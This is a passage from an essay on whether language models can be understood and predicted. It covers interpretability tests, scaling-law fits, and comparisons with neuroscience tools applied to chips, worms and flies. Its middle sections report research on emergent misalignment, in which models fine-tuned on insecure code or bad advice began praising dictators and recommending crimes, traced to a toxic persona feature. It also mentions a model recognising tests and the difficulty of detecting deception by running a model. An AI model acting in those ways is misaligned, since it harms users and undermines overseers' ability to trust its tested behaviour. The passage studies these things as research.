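The other reply is to set a stricter test for explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the form of the steps it carries out, and that a good account has to match these steps at every layer as well as the final answer. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an account to cover all of the network's internal states, with a justification for anything left out. They say that choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough, because simplicity didn't narrow the candidates to one in their experiments. Compact proofs are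 a stricter test that worked, since they exposed the weaknesses of two accounts of the networks that combine shuffles. Both replies involve getting a better idea of what an explanation is, rather than using more computing power.

The problem gets worse if researchers can match neurons to steps in any way they like. Suppose someone claims that a model has already worked out the answer "Austin" in its first layer, because a program that reads the activations there outputs "Austin" for a question about Dallas. Those activations identify the word "Dallas", and if the program contains a table of cities and state capitals, it can do the rest itself. Its output is then little evidence that the model had worked out the answer by that layer. With a flexible enough program, researchers could "find" almost any calculation in almost any network that preserves its input.

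Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only simple translations, such as treating each concept as a direction in the space of activations. That works if models store concepts as directions. Sharkey and colleagues say that many concepts seem to be stored this way, but that some models also store things in other ways. To choose the right restriction, researchers need to know how networks represent things, which is part of what they hoped to learn from the method.

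### Readable features in untrained networks

Features need labels, and there are too many to label by hand. At a minute each, the 30 million features in the largest replacement network for Claude 3.5 Haiku would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. So researchers have another language model read passages in which a feature is active and write a description of it. To test the description, they give a model passages with some words marked and ask it to use the description to judge which marks correctly show where the feature was active.

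Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to networks with no learned computation to explain. They replaced the weights of several open Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with random numbers of about the same size. In one version they kept the table that turns each token into its first list of numbers, and in another they randomised that as well. They also used the models from before training began. They trained sparse autoencoders on all of these and on the normal models, then had the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 label and test 100 features from each autoencoder.

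In the largest model Heap and colleagues tested, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest, the random versions scored lower, so the test could still distinguish them. Heap and colleagues also fed a trained model pure noise, giving a word a different starting list of numbers each time it appeared. Those scores were close to chance, which shows that the test can produce low scores when there is nothing to find.

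A random network can have readable features because the text going into it is already orderly. Every time the word "serendipitous" appears, it starts out as the same list of numbers, and layers of random arithmetic will usually keep it distinguishable from other words. An autoencoder can find a feature for the word, and a language model can label that feature correctly, but the label describes the text and not anything the network has learned.

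Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models when they used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. Entropy is 0 bits if all of a feature's activity falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. It stayed low in the random models but rose in the later layers of the trained ones, as one would expect if features there stand for more abstract things. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in a model trained on chess games than in a random one. So autoencoders can find something real in trained networks, but the usual score doesn't measure it.

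*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a related test, in which researchers fixed either the autoencoder's encoder or its decoder at random values and trained only the rest. These autoencoders did only modestly worse than fully trained ones by several standard measures, including how well the language model still predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activations. A version whose dictionary could move slightly from its random starting point did about as well as the fully trained ones, and sometimes better. In detecting a concept from the best five features, the gap was 3 to 8 per cent.

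If a nearly random dictionary scores about as well as a carefully trained one, a good score is weak evidence that the trained dictionary contains the model's own concepts. Some of its features may still be real. When Anthropic's researchers swapped features for Texas with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which would be hard to explain if the features were meaningless. Experiments that change the model are better evidence than labels, although they take more work and, as the XOR network shows, their results can also fit more than one explanation.

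Neuroscientists have had similar trouble. In 2009 a group put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found spots of apparent brain activity. They had deliberately left out the usual correction for looking in thousands of places at once. The same problem arises with a dictionary of 64,000 features. If each has a one in a thousand chance of seeming to match some concept by luck, about 64 of them will. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely run their methods on random networks too, to see what results they get when there is nothing to find. This missing control takes some extra computing, but any laboratory could have run it.

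### What more labour has bought

Automatic labelling is a fair test of the simplest version of the scale view, which holds that people know how to explain a model and lack only the labour to do it. Machines can now supply that labour for one task, labelling features by the million, but the labels describe only when features are active. Sharkey and colleagues say that a full account of a component should also cover its effect on the rest of the model, which a label based on passages of text doesn't. The scores in Heap and colleagues' experiment suggest that even the labels may reveal little about what the model learned.

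Extra labour is useful because labels save people a lot of reading and help someone studying one behaviour decide where to look. But it produces understanding only if there is a way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. An AI system could quickly produce all 45,543 interpretations of the XOR network, and each of them would pass the test.

More capable systems might come up with better tests as well as more labels. That would close the gap in understanding with new ideas, as the missing-knowledge view predicts, even if the ideas came from a machine. These systems would still face the same limits on search as people, because Adolfi and colleagues' proofs apply to any method that runs on a computer.

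### Explanations that only a machine can hold

Suppose an interpretability system found a complete and accurate explanation of a language model, but no person could follow it. Whether anyone would then understand the model depends on why people couldn't follow the explanation.

An explanation of a language model might be too long for a person to read in full. In 1976 two mathematicians proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Mathematicians can follow the method and any single case they choose. An explanation of a language model might be similar, with millions of readable parts and a machine to find the relevant ones. It seems right to call that kind of access understanding.

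The explanation might instead rest on a concept that people can't learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such concepts alien, as distinct from unfamiliar ones, which people could learn with effort and a good teacher. Explanatory Optimism is their name for the conjecture that people can understand everything important in such a system, given enough time, notes and other tools. The weaker form is that people can understand most of it. Interpretability needs at least the weaker form to be true, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they offer no argument for it. They also leave the conjecture's precise definition to others.

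If there are important alien concepts, a machine could answer questions about the model, but people would have to trust its answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a prediction without an explanation to the word of an oracle, which people can believe only for outside reasons, such as its track record. Such a machine might be very useful, and by Sharkey and colleagues' practical definition of understanding, the people and the machine together might even count as understanding the model. But the people wouldn't know why the model did what it did, and they would have a second system they couldn't explain.

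People could sometimes check a machine's work without understanding it. A short program can verify each step of a proof, even one far too long for anyone to read. A machine could therefore prove that a model will never do some particular thing, and people could trust the result even if they couldn't explain why it holds. This would be very useful for safety, provided someone could state precisely what the model must never do.

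## Can behaviour be predicted without running the model?

Developers can often predict a new model's average error before they train it. They are worse at predicting its score on a particular test, and they often have no idea how it will respond to a kind of request that nobody has tried.

### Average error

The average error is the loss on text that the model hasn't seen. To find out how it depends on size, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models and fitted one formula to their losses:

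L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the predicted loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens of training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, because nobody can be sure how a sentence such as "My favourite colour is" will end. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from a limited number of weights, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from a limited amount of training text. The researchers chose the constants E, A, B, a and b to fit their results, and published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

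Chinchilla, the model they built to test their conclusions, has 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values, Nᵃ is about 4,870 and Dᵇ is about 2,520, so

L ≈ 1.69 + 406.4/4,870 + 410.7/2,520 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14 per cent. Doubling the number of weights would lower the middle term only from 0.083 to 0.066.

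The formula was fitted to models with at most about 16 billion weights, so Chinchilla, with 70 billion, tested whether it held for larger models. The results from the smaller models implied that Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion weights, was far too large for the computing power used to train it. Chinchilla used about the same computing power, with a quarter of the weights and over four times as much training text. It predicted every kind of text in a large standard collection better than Gopher did.

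The published constants were wrong, though. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 data points off one of the original charts and fitted the formula again. They found that rounding the constants had distorted the predictions, and that the program searching for the best constants had stopped too early. For Chinchilla, the three sets of constants give:

| Constants | E | Limited weights | Limited text | Predicted loss |
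|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rounded | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Original, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| Refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The corrected fit predicts almost the same loss as the original, but the shortage of text accounts for less than half as much of it. For someone planning a model, the original constants imply training on about 70 tokens of text per weight, and the corrected ones about 20. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per weight, which agrees with two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues tried. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also concludes that their practical advice holds up.

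Predictions get much less certain as they extend further beyond the observed training runs. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for constants that fitted each of four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard procedure's. They used these constants to predict losses at 300 times the computing power of the largest run. The most pessimistic constants implied that a given loss would require between 14 and 146 times as much computing power as the most optimistic ones implied. Some of that difference arises because the standard procedure misses the best fit. But even in a set of artificial data, two fits within 1 per cent of the best possible one gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 75.

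A formula with five constants can predict a model's average error despite the volume of detail inside it, but nobody knows why the error follows a formula of this kind. Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations, including superposition and patterns in the data, but no theory can reliably predict the exponents a and b for realistic networks. Kepler was in a similar position when he described the orbits of the planets decades before Newton explained them.

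### Learning rates

Developers can also use a small model to predict a good learning rate for a large one, and in this case they partly know why the prediction works.

Adam, a common update rule for language models, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate at each training step. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs of size 1, each multiplied by its weight, and the learning rate is 0.001. If all the weights move in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. With 10,000 inputs, the total would rise by 10, which could destroy what the neuron had already learned. Dividing the learning rate by ten brings the rise back to 1.

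The full method, the maximal update parameterization, rescales different layers differently and comes from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks. Theorists derived this prediction from an account of a mechanism, whereas the formula for the loss was not derived that way. But the mechanism here is how one step of training changes a neuron, and a developer who understands it perfectly still won't know what the neuron does in the finished model.

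### Scores on tasks

Most people care less about a model's loss than about whether it can pass an exam or fix a bug. In 2021, 73 experienced forecasters predicted that the best model would score 57.1 per cent by June 2022 and 63.4 per cent by June 2023 on MMLU, a test with questions from 57 subjects. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent in March 2022.

A lower loss also didn't improve every score. Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher in 51 of the subjects, the same in two, and lower in four, including formal logic and college mathematics.

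*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains part of why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. The loss depends only on the probability of the right answer, but the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong ones. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the most tempting wrong answer 0.01. A larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The loss on the right answer has fallen from 3.9 to 3.2, as a scaling law would predict, but the larger model gets the question wrong where the smaller one got it right.

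To see how much this matters, Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models, with up to 13 billion weights, on twelve sets of questions. For each question, they measured how closely the models' scores correlated with the computing power used in training. On one set, ARC Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions when the score was the logarithm of the right answer's probability. It was above 0.75 for only 40 per cent when they compared the right answer with the other options, and for even fewer when they simply marked each answer right or wrong.

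Some researchers had blamed such unpredictability on all-or-nothing marking, which can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that giving partial credit solved only part of the problem here. Partial-credit scores followed computing power more closely than right-or-wrong scores did, but less closely than the probability of the right answer alone. They suggest forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well. They also cite work in which the average score over dozens of tests followed a clearer trend than the score on any single test.

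If this suggestion works, some of the difficulty is simply that forecasters have to track more quantities. But they might still not know why a model comes to prefer a particular wrong answer as it grows, and more measurements of the same kind wouldn't necessarily show why.

### Training on insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that had security flaws. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, praising dictators and recommending crimes. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

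*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. When they presented the same kind of code as material for a computer security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the flawed code alone couldn't explain the change.

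Researchers at OpenAI got similar results by training models on other kinds of bad answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, it began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Wang and colleagues call the phenomenon surprising because people would describe the training and the result so differently, for example as "insecure code" and "generally evil".

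The change showed up in response to an ordinary request, "I need money, and quick." But to see it, a developer had to think of asking a model trained on car repairs about money.

### The mechanism found afterwards

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing GPT-4o's activations before and after the extra training. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, picked the thousand whose average activity had risen the most, and tested the effect of strengthening each one. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest seemed to represent a toxic character, or persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better.

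This suggests that GPT-4o had learned to represent such characters from its original training text, and that the bad answers made one of them more active. In hindsight, someone who took the intentional stance might have guessed this, because a person who secretly sabotages a customer's code is probably untrustworthy in other matters.

Nadaf tested the idea on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful training, Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, presenting them once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a cautious one. The differences in the model's activations gave a small set of directions for the persona. Removing these directions throughout the harmful training lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to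 the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.

That is good evidence of a cause, though it comes from one model. The removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was trained on, so it may have blocked more than the spread to other subjects. The original contrast between insecure and educational code didn't reappear. In Nadaf's training runs, between 1.8 and 5.2 per cent of answers were misaligned after the insecure code, and between 4.5 and 8.0 per cent after the educational version. A prediction based on the earlier result would have put them in the opposite order.

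Knowing about personas has made some predictions possible. Wang and colleagues report that the toxic feature sometimes revealed a problem before their sample of answers did. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that they could use a model's activations on test questions before narrow training to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards.

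*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) describes another warning sign that researchers can measure before training, which is how strongly a model disbelieves the answers it will be trained on. The researchers trained the model Qwen3.6-27B on false but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. In all four subjects, the more strongly the model had disbelieved the answers, the more often it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions after training. For mathematics, the rate was 4 per cent after training on mildly wrong answers and over 60 per cent after training on the most wrong.

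That may not hold for every kind of training. Wang and colleagues found that training on subtly wrong advice misaligned GPT-4o slightly more than training on glaringly wrong advice. This may be partly because the glaringly wrong advice produced absurd replies more often, and they didn't count those as misaligned.

A second experiment in *Knowingly Wrong* shows a larger gap. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught the model twelve falsehoods about current events in two ways. They produced one set of training answers by instructing a model to assert the falsehood and never admit it, and another by describing a world in which the falsehood was true. The first set misaligned the model more for 11 of the 12 falsehoods. No inspection of the training data revealed this beforehand. Filters for harmful content flagged at most 2.2 per cent of any set. Directions for traits such as dishonesty did detect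 that both sets were false, but not which would cause more misalignment. The misalignment did track how strongly the model still believed the truth after training, but measuring that requires training the model.

This history fits the missing-knowledge view fairly well. Reading the 6,000 examples more carefully would probably not have led anyone to expect praise for dictators, and the idea of a persona explained a lot at once. But explanations have improved faster than predictions. Researchers can now identify and change part of the mechanism, yet they still fail to predict which of two harmless-looking datasets will lead to worse behaviour.

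### Systems without a shortcut

Even a complete explanation of some systems might not help anyone predict their behaviour. Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if the quickest way to find out what it will do is to run it step by step.

One of Wolfram's examples is Rule 30, which starts as a row of white cells with one black cell in the middle. Each new row is worked out from the last. A cell becomes black if its left neighbour was black, or if at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black, but not if both conditions hold. The middle column begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, black, black. This rule is the whole mechanism, and anyone can understand it in a minute, yet nobody knows a quick way to get the colour of the billionth cell in this column. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether there is one, so even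 his own showcase example had not been proved irreducible.

Irreducibility isn't the same as chaos. The population formula that Stein and Raidl use to illustrate sensitivity in training is chaotic, but with their growth rate of 4 it has a shortcut:

x after n generations = sin²(2ⁿ × arcsin √x₀)

For a starting value x₀ of 0.51 and n = 10, this gives 0.530, the same as working through all ten generations. (To look further ahead, one needs to know the starting value to more and more digits.)

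Peter Park applies the idea to AI in *The limited upside of interpretability*. He thinks advanced AI systems will plausibly be irreducible because, like ecosystems and brains, they have many parts that interact with one another and with a changing environment. If so, studying such a system's circuits won't predict what it will do in some environment more efficiently than running it in that exact environment. He makes an exception for coarse models, which leave out most of the detail. For example, an ecologist may be unable to predict which species of tree will fill a particular gap in a forest, but can still predict roughly what mixture of species the forest will have.

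Park argues by analogy, and nobody has proved that any trained language model is irreducible. For single tokens, the claim seems to be false much of the time. Many companies speed up a large model by having a small one guess the next few tokens, which the large one then checks all at once. This saves time only because the guesses are often right. (The small model doesn't explain the large one, of course, so this is another case of prediction without explanation.)

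Predicting a model's answer may take less computation than running the model, even when the request involves an irreducible process. Suppose someone asks a language model for the thousandth row of Rule 30, and it correctly works through every row before that. There may be no way to skip the rows, but an ordinary program needs only a few operations per cell, while a model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Anyone who knew what procedure the model was following could therefore get the answer with far less computation. Irreducibility, if it is real, may belong to some of the problems people give a model rather than to the model itself.

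Park's worry is stronger for a system that acts in the world for weeks. Its next action depends on what people and other programs do, which nobody could learn from its weights, even with more labour or a better theory of neural networks. The same limit would apply to a simple program whose author understood every line.

### Rough predictions

Coarse regularities can hold even when the details are unpredictable. In Rule 30, black cells can spread by at most one place per row in each direction, so we know without running anything that a cell more than a thousand places from the middle will be white in the thousandth row. Measured average loss is steady for a different reason. If the losses on individual tokens typically differ from their average by 2 or 3, and do so independently, the average over a million tokens will typically be off by only 0.002 or 0.003. This doesn't explain why the loss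 falls as it does when models grow.

One reader replied to Park that nobody can predict AlphaZero's moves without running it, but anyone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might find a calculation that a model uses to check whether it is being tested, and learn something important without being able to predict a single sentence it writes. Another reader thought Park's argument would also imply that we can't predict people, who are at least as complicated as AI systems, yet we predict them quite well from their goals and habits. A third objected to treating irreducibility as all or nothing, since some systems are harder to predict than others.

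Park agreed with much of this, including that knowing a person's goals helps to predict their behaviour. But he doubted that researchers could quickly learn a model's goals from its internals, or rely on that knowledge in an unfamiliar environment.

Developers can't always find out what a model will do by running it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but even the sensible ones are too many to try. If a model can recognise a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 could, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of what it will do elsewhere. And as one of the replies pointed out, to find out whether a model is deceptive by running it, developers would have to give it a chance to deceive them.

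The prediction needed is a rough one that covers many inputs at once, such as "this model won't help anyone write malware". Neither irreducibility nor the model's size rules out such a prediction. But the true statement might have many exceptions, and finding them among 10⁹⁴ prompts is hard partly because there are so many prompts. Park pointed out that a rough model built on familiar cases isn't guaranteed to work in unfamiliar ones. One reader replied that this is true of every science except fundamental physics, and that rough models fail often in ecology but work well in chemistry. Nobody can yet say which of the two the study of language models will resemble.

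## How the understanding of language models compares with that of brains

Nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons, and scientists can record from only a tiny fraction of them at a time. A language model's developers have every weight and can record every activation. Developers are ahead of neuroscientists on some questions, but neither group can explain how its subject puts a sentence together. This suggests that missing data isn't the main obstacle to explaining how something produces language.

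### What researchers can observe

Neurons communicate mainly at synapses, junctions where one cell releases chemicals that excite or inhibit the next. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Biologists have complete connectomes for only a few small animals, including the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly.

| | Language model | Worm or fly | Human brain |
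|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Engineers specified all of it | Complete maps | No complete map |
| Connection strengths | Every weight, exactly | The number of synapses, but mostly not their strength | Hardly any |
| Activity | Every activation, for any prompt | In the worm, nearly all neurons in the head of an immobilised animal | At best some hundreds of single neurons, or averages over large areas |
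| Interventions | Any weight or activation, set to any value | Single neurons or types of neuron | Mainly injuries, surgery and electrical or magnetic stimulation |
| Exact repetition | Yes, with the same random choices and computer settings | No | No |
| Copies | As many as one likes | Other animals with similar wiring | None |

A language model's weights can be copied completely in minutes, but mapping even a small animal's brain takes far more work. People spent 33 person-years correcting the computer's tracing of neurons for the first complete fly connectome, according to Mineault (2026) in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. The connectome shows how many synapses connect two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or what electrical properties the neurons have.

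Developers can also save a model's weights throughout training and go back to them later, whereas neuroscientists can't return a brain to an earlier stage of its development. Nanda and colleagues used saved weights to trace how a circuit for addition formed.

### Neuroscientists' tools on a microchip

Many neuroscientists believe that their field mainly needs more data. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this by applying the field's standard analyses to a device that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran early Apple and Atari machines. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip's silicon and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it and record the state of every transistor, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders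 and Pitfall, as three behaviours of an animal.

Engineers explain that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The adding part consists of one-bit adders, each of which takes two bits and outputs a sum bit, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and a carry bit, which is 1 if both are. Each adder is made of a few logic gates, and each gate of a few transistors. Students learn all of this, so Jonas and Kording knew what a successful analysis would find.

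The first analysis used an algorithm to sort some of the chip's transistors into types by their connections. The types partly matched real functions, such as holding a value from one step to the next. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the sorting didn't reveal how the chip computes anything.

Jonas and Kording next disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still got as far as its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. In their 2016 preprint, 186 transistors were essential to just one game. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs does one small job, such as part of an addition, so it would be misleading to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor". It may be essential to that game only because the other two don't need that job while they start up.

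Neuroscientists often measure a neuron's "tuning", meaning which stimuli make it most active. Jonas and Kording measured how often each transistor switched on at different brightnesses of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to a particular brightness. None of the five they show has a direct role in setting the pixel's brightness, and they suspect that the tuning reflects different stages of the game.

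Other analyses made the chip look like a brain. Most pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, yet larger groups switched on together far more often than independent transistors would. The same pattern occurs in neurons. When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity over regions of the chip, they got rhythms that resembled brain waves. In the chip, these rhythms are by-products of the computation, though some neuroscientists think such rhythms help brain regions communicate.

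A method called Granger causality tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity. It correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which stores the results of arithmetic. For Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. For Donkey Kong, it wrongly showed communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

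Finally, Jonas and Kording used a statistical method to summarise all the transistors' activity as six patterns. Two followed the chip's clock and one followed the signal for reading or writing memory. These signals are real and important, but someone who knew only about them couldn't say what the chip does with the data it reads.

The analyses produced some true findings and some false ones, but none revealed the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions. Recording more data from the same three games would hardly have helped, though a better experiment might have. Jonas and Kording say that damaging the chip's transistors could have been more informative if they had made it repeat one arithmetic operation. They used whole games because biologists can rarely get a brain to do just one thing. They also simulated only the first few seconds of each game, and describe their own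 use of the methods as naïve. A good neuroscientist would have looked for an adder directly, but only if they had already thought that the chip might contain one.

### Whether a chip is a fair substitute

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is very different from a processor. Neurons are slower than transistors but work in parallel, are partly random, and receive thousands of times as many inputs. Evolution produced the brain, while a small team designed the chip in a few years. But they argue that many of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse, and they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains.

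This reply is only partly convincing. In a simple processor, nearly every task uses the same adder. A mammal's brain is much more specialised, as Jonas and Kording themselves say, so damage to one area can be more informative. Doctors have long known that damage to part of the visual cortex causes blindness in a corresponding part of the field of view. From this they can learn something about what the area is for, but not how it works.

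*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes these networks as a more brain-like substitute for the chip. Artificial neurons, like real ones, combine many inputs into one output and acquire their connection strengths by learning. Networks trained to recognise objects also predict activity in the visual cortex of monkeys fairly well. Yet experimenters have complete access to these networks, as they do to the chip.

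Lindsay wants neuroscientists to apply a tool to an artificial network, use the result to form a hypothesis about how the network works, and test it with a new experiment. If the hypothesis fails, the tool has produced a plausible but false story. Researchers can't blame this failure on an unrecorded brain region or a change of mood, as they could with an animal, and Lindsay expects them to learn that "the recording technology was never the only bottleneck".

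Experiments on artificial networks found that a neuron's preference for a particular stimulus matters much less than expected, and that networks with stronger preferences sometimes perform worse. Neuroscientists had assumed for decades that a neuron with a strong preference for a stimulus must be important for processing it. Lindsay suggests that the habit of studying single neurons comes partly from old equipment, which could record only one neuron at a time.

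Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, and Lindsay considers this an advantage over the chip. Researchers who know the answer may steer their analysis towards it without noticing. But without a known answer to check against, a wrong explanation can pass the follow-up experiment. Both accounts of the card-shuffling networks had passed their discoverers' tests before Wu and colleagues showed that neither was adequate. A tool should probably have to work both on a system with a known answer and on one that has learned.

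Interpretability researchers have in effect been carrying out much of Lindsay's proposal, and have run into some of the same problems as neuroscientists, including false positives. Lindsay also considers the claim that trained networks have no explanation people could grasp, and asks why brains should be any different if that is true. She thinks it reasonable to expect that a network or a brain can be described more briefly than by listing every connection and activity, but doesn't claim that the description will be satisfying.

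### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. In 1986, after more than a decade of work, biologists published a wiring diagram of them traced from electron microscope images. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, the diagram had a major gap in the ventral cord, which runs along the body, and other researchers later filled much of it.

Forty years after the worm's wiring was mapped, nobody can fully explain its behaviour. The wiring diagram is far from complete data, though writers often cite the worm as proof that complete data don't produce understanding. Biologists found how incomplete the diagram was when they measured how signals travel between neurons. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues bred worms whose neurons switch on in response to light and glow when active. In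 113 worms, they stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the others. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head, and found clear evidence of a signal in 1,310 of them.

They then used the wiring diagram to predict the signals, including those that pass through several neurons. Pairs with strong predicted signals tended to respond more strongly, but overall the agreement was poor. The predictions fitted the size of the responses worse than guessing the same average response for every pair.

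One reason is that wiring doesn't always show whether a connection excites or inhibits. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with one chemical, but in practice excites it with others. When Randi and colleagues chose the strength and sign of each connection to best fit their measurements, the agreement improved but remained poor.

Neurons also send signals outside the wiring, by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides that drift through the surrounding fluid to other neurons with the right receptors. In mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release, the signals matched the wiring somewhat better. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023) provides a draft map of this network, based on which neurons produce each neuropeptide and which have receptors for it.

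The same stimulation also produced different responses on different occasions, sometimes changing from excitation to inhibition. How a worm's neurons respond depends on what it has just been doing, and one worm differs slightly from another. The worms in Randi and colleagues' study were immobilised and less active than normal.

Unlike developers of language models, worm biologists have been short of data for much of the past forty years. The worm is therefore weak evidence that people can have complete data about a system and still not understand it. ARC's network with 432 weights is much better evidence, because its researchers had all the measurements.

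*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulates a core group of the worm's neurons that control movement. When undisturbed, the simulated network settles into a state that favours crawling forwards, a bias another study had also found.

### The fly

The fruit fly's brain is hundreds of times larger than the worm's nervous system, yet connectomes have led to some impressive predictions about the fly's brain. In 2024 a large collaboration published the complete connectome of a female fly's brain. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne et al., 2024) used it to simulate about 127,000 neurons.

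Shiu and colleagues used a very simple model of a neuron. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of each neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. The voltage leaks away unless it reaches a threshold, at which point that neuron fires too. If each synapse adds 0.3 millivolts and the threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, a neuron with ten synapses onto another adds 3 millivolts each time it fires, so three firings in quick succession will make the other neuron fire. They gave every neuron the same properties, mostly from earlier studies, and adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse.

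A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. When Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar-sensing neurons in their simulation, the neuron that lifts the proboscis fired. After they shuffled the connection strengths, that neuron fired in only one of 100 simulations.

They also tested predictions on live flies. They simulated activating 106 types of neuron from the part of the brain that controls feeding. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did when the researchers activated them with light. Four of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect also made the fly extend it, so the model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. That is less impressive than it sounds, because only 14 types had the effect and always guessing "no effect" would have been right 87 per cent of the time. But the model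 found 10 of those 14 with one false alarm.

At least one of the simulation's failures has a likely explanation. A type of neuron called Phantom makes the fly extend its proboscis, although it only inhibits other neurons. It probably does this by silencing a second neuron that normally inhibits a third. Simulated neurons are silent until something excites them, so Phantom had nothing to silence.

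In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, connected as in the fly's visual system. They didn't know how the neurons respond or how strong each synapse is, so they estimated these values by using gradient descent to train the network to detect movement in video clips. Because the same small circuit repeats across the fly's eye, they had to estimate only 734 values for a network with over 1.5 million connections.

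Each training run produced a somewhat different network, so the researchers trained 50 and examined the ten that detected movement best. Some neurons in the fly respond mainly when a scene gets brighter and others when it gets darker. Together, the ten networks correctly predicted this preference for all 32 neuron types in which biologists had measured it. They also identified the two known families of neurons that respond to movement in a particular direction. When the researchers kept the wiring but set the other parameters at random, the network still predicted responses to light and dark but did badly on direction. Evidently the wiring contains a lot of information about the mechanism but doesn't fully determine it.

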